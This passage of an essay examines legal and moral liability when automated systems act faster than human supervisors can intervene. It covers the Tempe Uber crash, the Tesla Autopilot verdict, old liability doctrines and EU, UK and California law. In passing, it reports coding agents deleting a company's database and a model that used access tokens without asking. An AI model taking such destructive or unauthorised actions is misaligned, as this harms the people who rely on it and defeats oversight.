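Elish also mentions operators' tendency to become "liability sponges". The legal scholar Melanie Fink has raised a related worry about people who oversee AI systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and an organisation could try to satisfy it by appointing somebody who then bears the liability for failures they could not have prevented. Unlike a crumple zone, which may form by accident, this person can be chosen in advance. There is little official advice on how to avoid this with fast AI agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini,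 Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents as of early 2026.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software. Rafaela Vasquez, who worked for Uber, was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the software, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency.

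The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and cameras.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
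| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Detects a bicycle directly ahead, too late to steer around it, and suppresses braking | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
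| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) | |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian. Whenever it changed its classification, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber trained its operators to expect such people, and operators told the NTSB they encountered them routinely.

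Uber had added the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator could take over, but she got no alert that the suppression had begun. After that, the car would brake if it could still avoid a crash within set braking limits. If not, it would only sound an alert and slow gradually, even though harder braking would have softened the impact.

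When the suppression began, the car was travelling at 43 mph and Herzberg was about 22 metres away. If the car had immediately braked at the software's maximum of 7 metres per second squared, I roughly calculate that it would have reached her at about 18 mph instead of 39, and she would have had slightly longer to get out of the way. But the software also limited how abruptly braking could build up, so the car could not have braked that hard immediately even without the suppression.

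The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving because its radar and the radar in Uber's system could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

### What the operator could have prevented

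Vasquez could probably have prevented Herzberg's death by watching the road. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, and the road ahead had streetlights and a clear view. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding, depending on whether she spotted Herzberg during the curve or after it.

The lower figure leaves little time to react, since drivers in takeover experiments took 2.7 seconds on average. But it also seems too low. The NTSB apparently subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time left before impact, but a braking car takes longer to reach the same spot. The car was 74 metres away when it left the curve and needed about 22 metres to stop, so the operator had around 2.6 seconds to start braking. An attentive operator with a foot over the brake should usually manage that. Slowing down without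 stopping might also have been enough, because it would have given Herzberg time to get clear.

When Vasquez looked up, about a second before impact, it was too late for her to avoid the collision. The alert came with 0.2 seconds left, which is too little time for anyone to react and brake. The software had been tracking something in the road for more than five seconds, but Uber's design gave her no benefit from this, so she could have saved Herzberg only if she had already been looking at the road.

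Uber had good reason to expect that some operators would not be watching the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its ban on phones. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's before the crash. About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in each car, which let it run more cars. The NTSB pointed out that the second employee could have noticed when the first wasn't paying attention.

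While the car was moving, Vasquez had spent 34% of her time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. That may excuse a wandering mind, but streaming a television programme is a choice, and a predictable choice can still be wrong. A shopkeeper who leaves the till open overnight should expect a theft, but the thief is still guilty. Likewise, Uber's carelessness about its operators does not excuse Vasquez for failing to watch the road.

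### One conviction

Polk, a county attorney, took the case because the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber. In a March 2019 letter, she wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but she gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). By then, Uber had settled with Herzberg's family and closed its testing programme in Arizona (Fortune, 2019).

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer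 replied that Uber should share the blame for leaving her without a second employee.

The guilty plea did not settle which phone Vasquez had been looking at. The NTSB concluded that it was her personal phone, which was streaming a show throughout the trip. Her lawyers said that the show was playing on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a messaging program used by Uber employees, on a work phone on her knee. If they were right, she was still not watching the road, but Uber's share of the blame looks larger.

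Vasquez had real control until the last second or so and gave it up, so she is not a clear example of a moral crumple zone, even though she is the only person a court convicted. The unfairness is more that others escaped blame than that she received it. The NTSB may have contributed to this by naming her failure to monitor the road as the "probable cause" and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, but a newspaper reader could easily take "probable cause" to mean "the person at fault".

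### Benavides v. Tesla

Criminal courts have to decide whether each defendant is guilty, but a civil jury can divide the fault, as one did in Miami in August 2025.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that can steer and control speed but needs constant supervision. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

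The jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has to pay compensation of $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

The plaintiffs argued that the car should have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check that they were paying attention, and braked for obstacles outside the lane. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, replies that these features were not standard in 2019 and that no car of the time would have prevented the crash. It adds that McGee overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that designing cars to brake for obstacles outside the lane would make them brake for hazards that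 aren't there.

McGee had more control than Vasquez. Nothing in the car's design stopped him from braking, and his foot was already on a pedal. The strongest complaint against Tesla is that it could expect drivers to relax when Autopilot was on but did too little to keep them watching. That would be a fault even though McGee could have prevented the crash himself.

The percentages determine who pays for what, not how blameworthy each of them was. A jury has to make them add up to 100 even if it thinks both behaved disgracefully. The $200 million suggests that the jurors took Tesla's conduct very seriously, although they gave the company the smaller share.

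Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has taken the case to the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, and several groups filed arguments supporting the company in July. *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026) objects to punishing a company when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The attorneys general of the three states want the court to throw out the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. A U.S. Chamber of Commerce case page (2026) lists the appeal as pending, with its latest entry on 9 July 2026.

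### How people divide blame in experiments

Juries and newspaper readers rely on ordinary intuitions about blame. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues tested these intuitions in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. They asked people to imagine that a car with two drivers had killed a pedestrian. The primary driver was in control, and the secondary driver could override the primary one. Either driver could be a human or a machine.

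In some cases, only one driver made a mistake. For example, the primary driver might be on a safe course until the secondary driver took over and steered into the pedestrian. Participants then mostly blamed the driver that had made the mistake, whether human or machine. In other cases, the primary driver was heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to step in, so both were at fault. When the two drivers at fault were a human and a machine, as in the Tempe crash, participants now blamed the machine less.

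Awad and colleagues concluded that the public may react too weakly to faults in automated cars when a human has also made a mistake. They therefore thought it risky to let juries set the safety standards for such cars, and suggested that legislators might have to do so.

In a 2022 experiment, Niek Beckers and colleagues asked people to judge crashes of partly automated cars, to test whether they would take into account that automation makes it harder for a driver to take over. Participants recognised that the driver had become less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed the driver most. So better information about reaction times may not be enough to stop a jury from blaming someone who was supervising in name only.

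People are not always lenient towards machines, however. Also in 2022, Peng Liu and Yong Du reported that participants judged a crash more harshly if the automation had caused it than if the human driver had. Their finding may differ because each crash had a single cause, whereas people have someone else to blame when a supervisor has failed to step in.

The participants in all these experiments read short descriptions that told them what had gone wrong, whereas jurors hear weeks of conflicting evidence and have to agree with one another. The Miami jury put most of the fault on the driver, much as the experiments would suggest, but it also judged Tesla harshly.

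### When it is fair to blame a supervisor

It is fair to blame a supervisor for failing to prevent a harm only if four conditions hold:

- *Enough time.* The required intervention time fits inside the intervention window for an attentive person doing this job, with all its other tasks.
- *Usable information.* The supervisor could tell from the available signs that something was wrong and what to do about it.
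- *Power to stop.* The supervisor had a control that worked and the authority to use it. Somebody who would be sacked for stopping a production line has little power to stop it, even with a button.
- *Free acceptance.* The supervisor understood what the role involved and could have refused it without serious loss.

Even if all four hold, a supervisor deserves no blame without having done something wrong, such as failing to pay attention.

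The Air France pilots had time and working controls, but the stall warning misled them, so blaming them for their later mistakes seems harsh. Blaming the pilot for first pulling the nose up is easier to defend, though Elish notes that the two junior pilots had little practice at flying without automation.

Vasquez meets the first three conditions. The software gave her no useful information, but she could have seen Herzberg through the windscreen. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* questions whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in her position to respond instantly. That expectation would be unreasonable, but Vasquez had more time than that.

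It is less clear whether she accepted the role. She had completed at least three weeks of training and had driven the route 73 times with the software in control. But she began training as the second person in a two-person car, and Uber then made it a job for one. Somebody who needs the wages may not feel free to object to that change. This would be a good excuse if the extra work had overwhelmed her, but it does little to excuse looking at a phone, which she could have put away without risking her job.

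Free acceptance is the condition that organisations are most likely to neglect, because a signature on a job description looks like consent. A person can't meaningfully accept responsibility for stopping a machine without knowing how long they will have to do it. Uber would have had to tell its operators that the car might delay braking for a second, without warning them, when they most needed it to brake.

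### A supervisor who would have been too late anyway

Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van half a second before a test car hits him. The operator is watching a film, but even the most attentive operator could not have stopped the car. The first condition fails, so she is not to blame for the child's death, though she is just as much to blame for watching the film as an operator who watches one on an empty road.

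Fischer and Ravizza describe a similar case. A man sees a child drowning and can't be bothered to help. Unknown to him, sharks in the water would have stopped him from reaching the child. Fischer and Ravizza hold that he is not responsible for failing to save the child, though he can be responsible for not trying. This seems right, even if his bad attitude makes it tempting to blame him for the death.

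The verdict changes if paying attention would have made the harm less severe. Suppose the car is doing 44 mph and the child appears a second and a half before impact. An attentive operator who takes a second to react can still brake hard enough to slow the car to about 32 mph before it hits the child. The child could then be injured rather than killed, and the operator watching the film is responsible for that difference.

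Somebody has to find out what an attentive person would have seen. Polk's letter asked for an expert analysis of this because she thought the video of the Tempe crash probably did not show events accurately. Police and NTSB investigators went back to the road at night with the same car, and an officer in dark clothes stood in for Herzberg with a bicycle. The officer driving could see the stand-in from 637 feet (194 metres) away. Without this kind of test, a company could claim that its supervisor would have prevented the accident by paying attention, and the supervisor would have trouble proving otherwise.

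If the test shows that no attentive person could have intervened, the supervisor's inattention made no difference to the victim. An engineer whose job is to watch a coding agent might be making tea when the agent deletes a database. If the agent's commands take effect immediately, the engineer could not have prevented the deletion by watching the screen. The engineer may deserve a reprimand for leaving the desk, but whoever relied on a person to stop such an agent is to blame for the lack of a safeguard.

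### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

British legislators have tried to settle in advance when the person in the driver's seat is responsible. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in case they need to step in immediately. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is then responsible to the regulator for how the car drives.

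Some authorised cars will still need a *user-in-charge*, a person who is in a position to take control but does not have to watch the road. While the car is driving itself, this person cannot be prosecuted for offences caused by how it drives, such as speeding or running a red light. They are still responsible for other things, such as insuring the car.

When the car needs the person to take over, it must issue a *transition demand*, which gives the person a set period in which to take control. The Act requires that

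1. the user can perceive the demand,
2. the period is long enough for the user to prepare and take control,
3. the car keeps driving safely and legally in the meantime, and
4. the car deals safely with the situation if the user does not respond.

The immunity ends when the period does, even if the user has done nothing. A person who sleeps through a proper demand can still be at fault, but an alert 0.2 seconds before a crash could not make the user responsible. The Act turns the conditions of time and information into requirements for the car. It does not fix a number of seconds, so its protection will depend on what regulators count as long enough.

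The company can also be criminally liable if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds safety information, and the offence is more serious if this leads to a death or serious injury.

Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but much of it depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the Department for Transport said it would implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, with small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. On that timetable, no user-in-charge can rely on the immunity yet.

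Neither Vasquez nor McGee would have qualified for the Act's protection, which covers people whom the car has released from watching the road. Uber's test car and Tesla's Autopilot both needed somebody to watch, so neither could have been authorised as self-driving. Drivers who have to supervise a partly automated car keep a driver's full responsibility. The Act does restrict how companies market such cars, and makes it an offence to mislead drivers into thinking that a car can drive itself.

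## How the law treats action through employees, animals and devices

Parliament wrote the Automated Vehicles Act for one kind of machine before many people had used one. Someone harmed by a trading program or a coding agent usually has to rely on much older rules about harm that people cause through employees, animals or devices. Courts developed many of these rules for defendants who were somewhere else when the harm happened, so they had to decide early on whether being unable to intervene was an excuse. The rules concern liability, and a company that isn't liable may still owe its victims an explanation.

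### Employees

An employer is *vicariously liable* for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, which means the employer has to pay even if it did nothing wrong. The traditional test, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), is whether the employer controls how the work is done, not only its result. Control here means the right to give instructions, even if the employer could not have given one in time.

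In Limpus v London General Omnibus Company (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus and damaged it. The company had given its drivers printed instructions not to race or obstruct other buses. It still had to pay, because the driver was doing his job, although in a forbidden way. If a human employee had deleted the PocketOS volume, an employer's written rule against destructive commands would have been an equally poor defence.

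An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee broke a legal duty, and software has no legal duties. The law currently treats AI as software or property, as Krook (2026) notes in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*. The American Law Institute's Restatement of agency law, an influential summary of court decisions, likewise treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. An agent in the legal sense must also consent to act for somebody else, so the term "AI agent" is misleading here.

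Air Canada seems to have hoped to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt. The chatbot wrongly said he could buy a full-price ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. A tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected that idea in 2024. It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and awarded Moffatt $812.02, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI defences.

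Treating software as a tool helped Moffatt, but it can leave other victims worse off. If a warehouse's forklift driver carelessly runs over a visitor's foot, the warehouse has to pay, even if it chose and trained the driver well. If a self-driving forklift does the same, the visitor has to show that some human was careless or that the forklift was defective. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by replacing an employee with a machine that makes the same mistakes. *Operational Agency* (2026) calls this a "systemic enterprise responsibility gap".

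*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) cites legal scholar Anat Lior's proposal to treat AI systems like employees for this purpose. Courts would then need a standard for deciding when a machine has been careless. Comparing machines with a careful human might excuse the fastest ones because, as with Himmelreich's test, a human in their place would have had no time to think. Comparing them with other machines of their kind would avoid this problem.

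*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that courts instead reconstruct how the human and the system planned the action between them. In one of its cases, this approach makes the developer liable as an independent contractor would be. The proposal depends on good records, and the paper acknowledges that strict liability serves victims better when the evidence is unavailable.

The company that makes the software can be an agent because it is a legal person. A US court has let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which makes applicant-screening software, on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers that used the software. PYMNTS' *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) presents the case as a preview of how vendors could become directly liable.

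### Duties that nobody can hand over

People are not usually liable for the mistakes of independent contractors, whom they hire to produce a result without directing the work. The main exception is a *non-delegable duty*. Someone with such a duty can hire a contractor to do the work but is still liable if the contractor does it carelessly.

In Maloney v. Rath (1968), the Supreme Court of California held a driver liable for her mechanic's carelessness. The mechanic had overhauled her brakes badly, and three months later they failed and she hit another car. She had no reason to suspect a fault and could not stop when it appeared, but the court ruled that drivers cannot delegate their duty to keep their brakes in order. The UK Supreme Court reached a similar result in Woodland v Essex County Council (2013). A ten-year-old girl had suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson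 run by contractors, and the court ruled that the council's duty of care to its pupils still covered the lesson.

The speed of events did not excuse the driver in Maloney, so this kind of duty seems well suited to fast machines. If a school replaced its lifeguard with an automatic drowning detector, it would be hard to argue that the school's duty had passed to the detector. However, both cases depended on human carelessness. The Californian court declined to make drivers liable for every brake failure, and Essex was liable only if somebody at the pool had been negligent. If everybody who built and installed the detector took proper care, the school might not have to pay. Courts have also recognised these duties mainly where somebody's physical safety is at stake, so a company that stores other businesses' data may not have one.

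### Dangerous animals and activities

Some rules make people liable even if no one was careless. The leading English case is Rylands v Fletcher, decided by the House of Lords in 1868. John Rylands, a mill owner in Lancashire, had hired competent people to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site and did not seal them properly, and the water broke through and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had to pay, even though he had not been careless, did not know about the shafts and could not have stopped the water once it was moving. Under the rule in this case, people who bring something likely to do harm onto their land are liable for the harm it does if it escapes.

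The House of Lords later narrowed the rule. In 1993 it required that the defendant could have foreseen the type of damage that occurred, and in 2003 it limited the rule to exceptionally dangerous uses of land. The rule therefore probably does not cover a program that escapes onto the internet.

The keeper of a dangerous animal is in much the same position as Rylands. In Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus (1957), a small dog barked at a circus elephant, which went after it and knocked down a booth with people inside. The elephant was well trained, but the circus had to pay because elephants as a species are dangerous. For an ordinary animal such as a dog, the old common law made keepers liable without fault only if they knew that the particular animal was dangerous. By analogy, a developer's test reports could matter a great deal because they show what the developer knew about its model. Anthropic's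 report that its model had sometimes used access tokens without asking is comparable to a keeper's knowledge that a dog has bitten before.

American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and would extend the idea to the development of frontier AI. The most recent Restatement has two requirements:

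1. the activity creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and
2. it is not in common use.

Weil argues that training and deploying frontier models is uncommon enough to meet the second requirement, because it takes so much computing power, and expects more dispute about the first. The first is easier to meet when a system acts too fast for anyone to intervene, because careful supervision then cannot remove much of the risk. The second is harder to meet for ordinary coding agents, which many companies now use. The rule is therefore easier to apply to a developer training a powerful model than to a company like PocketOS using one. It also concerns physical harm, and deleting a database probably does not count as physical harm.

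*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes another proposal, inspired by medieval dog law, from Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard. They sort AI systems by risk and by whether somebody can be held accountable for them. They compare a city's advice chatbot to a Pomeranian, and a system that decides which hospital patients to treat first to a pit bull, which has an owner but needs closer regulation. Open-source models that thousands of people copy are compared to foxes, and dangerous systems with no accountable owner to wolves, which medieval people tried to eliminate.

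"Domestication" in this scheme means how responsive a system is to the person or company using it. A very fast agent has an owner but cannot respond to a command that arrives after it has finished acting. It is therefore like a dog on a long lead, whose owner is easy to identify but may be able to do little in an emergency.

### Spring guns

Spring guns are the closest old equivalent of a machine that acts before anyone can intervene. In the 1820s a man named Holbrook grew valuable tulips in a walled garden about a mile from his house. After thieves stole some, he set up a gun that fired when somebody touched a wire, and put up no warning because he wanted to catch the thief. William Bird, who was 19, climbed the wall in daylight to fetch a neighbour's escaped peahen, and the gun shot him in the leg.

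In Bird v Holbrook (1828), the judges held Holbrook liable for injuries Bird suffered from a spring gun that Holbrook had set in his garden. One judge, Burrough, reasoned that Holbrook, had he been there, could not even have arrested Bird, and that people may not do indirectly what they are forbidden to do directly. Holbrook's absence was no excuse and probably made his position worse, because a person in the garden would have seen a young man chasing a bird, while the gun fired at whoever touched the wire.

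In Katko v. Briney (1971), the Iowa Supreme Court applied the rule that landowners may use a device to injure only people whom they could lawfully injure in the same way if they were present. After repeated break-ins at their empty farmhouse, Edward and Bertha Briney wired a shotgun to a bedroom door. It badly wounded Marvin Katko, who had broken in to steal old bottles and jars. The court upheld his $30,000 award despite the attempted theft and the "no trespassing" signs on the house.

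Suppose a bank sets a security agent to disable any computer that attacks its network. Criminals take over a hospital's computer and use it for an attack, and the agent shuts the computer down within a second. Nobody at the bank had the right to disable a hospital's computer, so the bank should not gain that right by having a machine do it. The bank can't use the lack of time to check whose computer it was as a defense, because it chose a device that would not check.

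Unlike most companies that deploy agents, Holbrook and the Brineys wanted to injure someone. The spring-gun cases show that people gain no extra right to do harm by arranging it in advance, but the cases do not settle who pays for an accident.

### Contracts made by software

Software also makes contracts without anyone reading them. These contracts can be binding. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* mentions American model legislation from 1999 that validates contracts formed by "electronic agents". It is harder to decide what happens when software agrees to terms that no sensible person would have accepted.

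On 19 April 2017, a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, cut off its supply of market prices. A trading program used there by a company called B2C2 fell back on a price its programmer had set for times when there was too little data. That price was ten bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine's own software automatically bought ether at this price for customers who had borrowed ether and appeared to have too little security for their loans. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

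People can sometimes escape a contract if they made a fundamental mistake and the other side knew it. In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), computer programs made the trades, and no human knew about them while they were happening. Most of the judges in Singapore's Court of Appeal therefore looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the program and anything he learned before the trades took place. Quoine would have had to show that he expected only a mistaken buyer to accept the price and meant to take advantage of that mistake. He had built in the price as a safeguard and had not foreseen what happened, so B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

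One judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. He thought the court should ask how an honest and reasonable trader would have reacted on seeing the trades, and he believed such a trader would have realised at once that something had gone wrong.

Mance's approach resembles the rule for spring guns, because it judges the absent person as if they were present. The majority's approach gives traders more certainty that a completed trade is final, but it can reward a programmer for not thinking about what might go wrong. The majority's approach may also work poorly for AI agents. The majority stressed that these programs were deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. A developer who trains a language model may never have considered anything like the offer it makes, and will then have no relevant knowledge for a court to examine.

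### Negligence before the act

Where none of these special rules applies, a victim usually has to prove negligence. In California, for example, a person is negligent if their conduct creates an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm, as the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains in *AB 316* (2025). When a human runs a machine, the victim often claims that the operator failed to stop it, but if nobody could have stopped it, the victim has to look for carelessness in how people designed, tested or limited it.

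Courts have long made this move. In United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank. The attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, so nobody on board could respond. The court held that the barge's owner should have had somebody aboard during working hours. The judge, Learned Hand, expressed the standard as a formula. If a precaution costs *B*, the probability of harm is *P* and the size of the loss is *L*, leaving out the precaution is negligent when

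*B* < *P* × *L*.

Speed affects *P*. In the earlier example, a machine makes a mistake in one job out of 1,000, and a supervisor catches nine mistakes out of ten. If each uncaught mistake costs $100,000, the expected loss is $10 a job. A confirmation step that would prevent every loss but costs $30 a job is too expensive for the law to require. If the machine becomes too fast to supervise, the expected loss rises to $100 a job, and leaving out the step becomes negligent. Courts rarely have such exact figures, but the example shows why being unable to intervene can create a duty to take some other precaution.

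A company can be liable for omitting a precaution even if its competitors omit it too. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), Hand's court held the owner of two tugs liable because they lacked working radios that could have warned them of a storm, although few tugs carried radios at the time. A court could similarly hold a company liable for building agents without confirmation steps, even if the rest of its industry does the same.

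Courts make allowances for people who face a sudden emergency, because nobody can weigh the options in a second. But the allowance does not protect defendants who carelessly created the emergency. It can therefore help a supervisor who had too little time to react, but it should not help a company that carelessly chose to run a machine too fast for anyone to react.

Several people can be negligent at once. A developer may be liable for poor testing or, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* suggests, for failing to warn customers that an agent might enter other companies' systems. The law firm adds that courts may look at how carefully a deployer chose its vendor. A Lawfare article argues that developers are best placed to find and fix defects, but that it makes little sense to hold only the developer liable if a doctor uses a tool knowing its error rate.

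Commentators disagree about how well negligence will work. *Operational Agency* warns that users can point to their lawful instructions and developers to the general purpose of their tool, so victims may struggle to prove that anyone could have foreseen the harm. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) says that for fully autonomous systems, liability depends on what the manufacturer could foresee. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), by contrast, argues that negligence and product liability already provide the basic tools. Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) likewise finds that AI mostly fits traditional law, and The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* reports that Herbosch wants to refine the law rather than overhaul it.

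Much of this, like tracing, depends on how precisely somebody must have foreseen the harm. Courts are often satisfied with the general type. In Hughes v Lord Advocate (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole in Edinburgh. A boy playing there knocked one in, and the explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held that it was enough that anyone could have predicted a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though nobody could have predicted the explosion. A court that took the same view of coding agents would need only evidence that an agent might delete data it could reach.

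### The EU Product Liability Directive

Product liability removes some of these problems because it depends on the machine's safety rather than anybody's conduct. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product, which American courts often refuse to do. An AI provider counts as a manufacturer whether customers install the software or use it over the internet. The directive exempts free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

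Even a manufacturer that was not careless has to pay for harm caused by its defective product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the recitals that explain the European Union's rules, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. Under the same recitals, manufacturers may have to allow for a user's lapse of concentration, so a maker of fast machines can't simply assume that somebody will be watching.

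The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them, but the Directive makes this easier. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose evidence. The court will presume a defect if the defendant refuses, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its connection with the damage, is likely. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

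This should help people harmed by very fast machines, whose only evidence may be the result. A manufacturer cannot avoid liability by proving that nobody had time to intervene, and the lack of a pause might itself be evidence of a defect. A later improvement is weaker evidence, since a product is not defective merely because a better version appears afterwards. If the Directive had applied to Railway, the addition of a 48-hour delay would not have been enough to prove that Railway's earlier system was defective.

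Manufacturers still have some defences, including one for defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under the manufacturer's control. This defence brings back part of the foreseeability problem, though the test is what science could have revealed, not what the manufacturer knew. Finland plans to keep excluding it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The law firm found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the Directive into national law by late summer, although all 27 countries had to do so by 9 December.

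The most important limits are on who can claim and for what. Only individuals, not companies, have a right to compensation, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. They cannot claim for property used only for work, data used even partly for work, or financial loss alone. If an agent first sold in 2027 deleted a family's only copies of their photographs, the family could claim. PocketOS and the car rental firms could not have claimed for any of their losses, even in Europe.

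Ordinary deployers also fall outside the Directive, unless they substantially modify a product or build it themselves. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but announced its withdrawal in February 2025, so claims against deployers still depend mostly on national law.

### Article 14 and the stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act aims to prevent harm and does not itself give victims a right to compensation. It requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, intervene in the system's operation, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

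The Article sets no minimum time for a person to intervene. A company could install a working stop button on a machine that does all its damage in half a second, although it would be hard to argue that this made oversight effective. A recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya recommends, where appropriate, built-in limits that the system cannot override. These are better suited to fast machines because they would work whether or not anyone was watching. But recitals only guide how courts read the binding rules.

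Article 14 does require a system's deployer to wait in one case. When a high-risk system identifies someone from biometric data, such as their face, the deployer generally may not act on the result until at least two competent people have checked it. Some police and border work is exempt.

Article 14 of the AI Act would probably not have covered the agent at PocketOS. The Act has no separate category for agents, and whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its use. Nannini and colleagues list recruitment agents as high-risk, but for coding agents they list only transparency duties under the Act. The Act could therefore require human oversight of a model when it ranks job applicants but not when the same model has access to a company's live database.

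The duty has also not taken effect yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed it, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists human oversight among the postponed duties. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment systems, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

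Once Article 14 applies, it could also help victims claim compensation. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court must presume that a product was defective if it did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. A missing or useless stop function might therefore be enough to shift the burden of proof to the manufacturer.

### California's AB 316

California has taken a simpler approach. Since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI cannot defend a lawsuit by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The legislature made this explicit in September 2025, after business groups objected that the bill might exclude such evidence.

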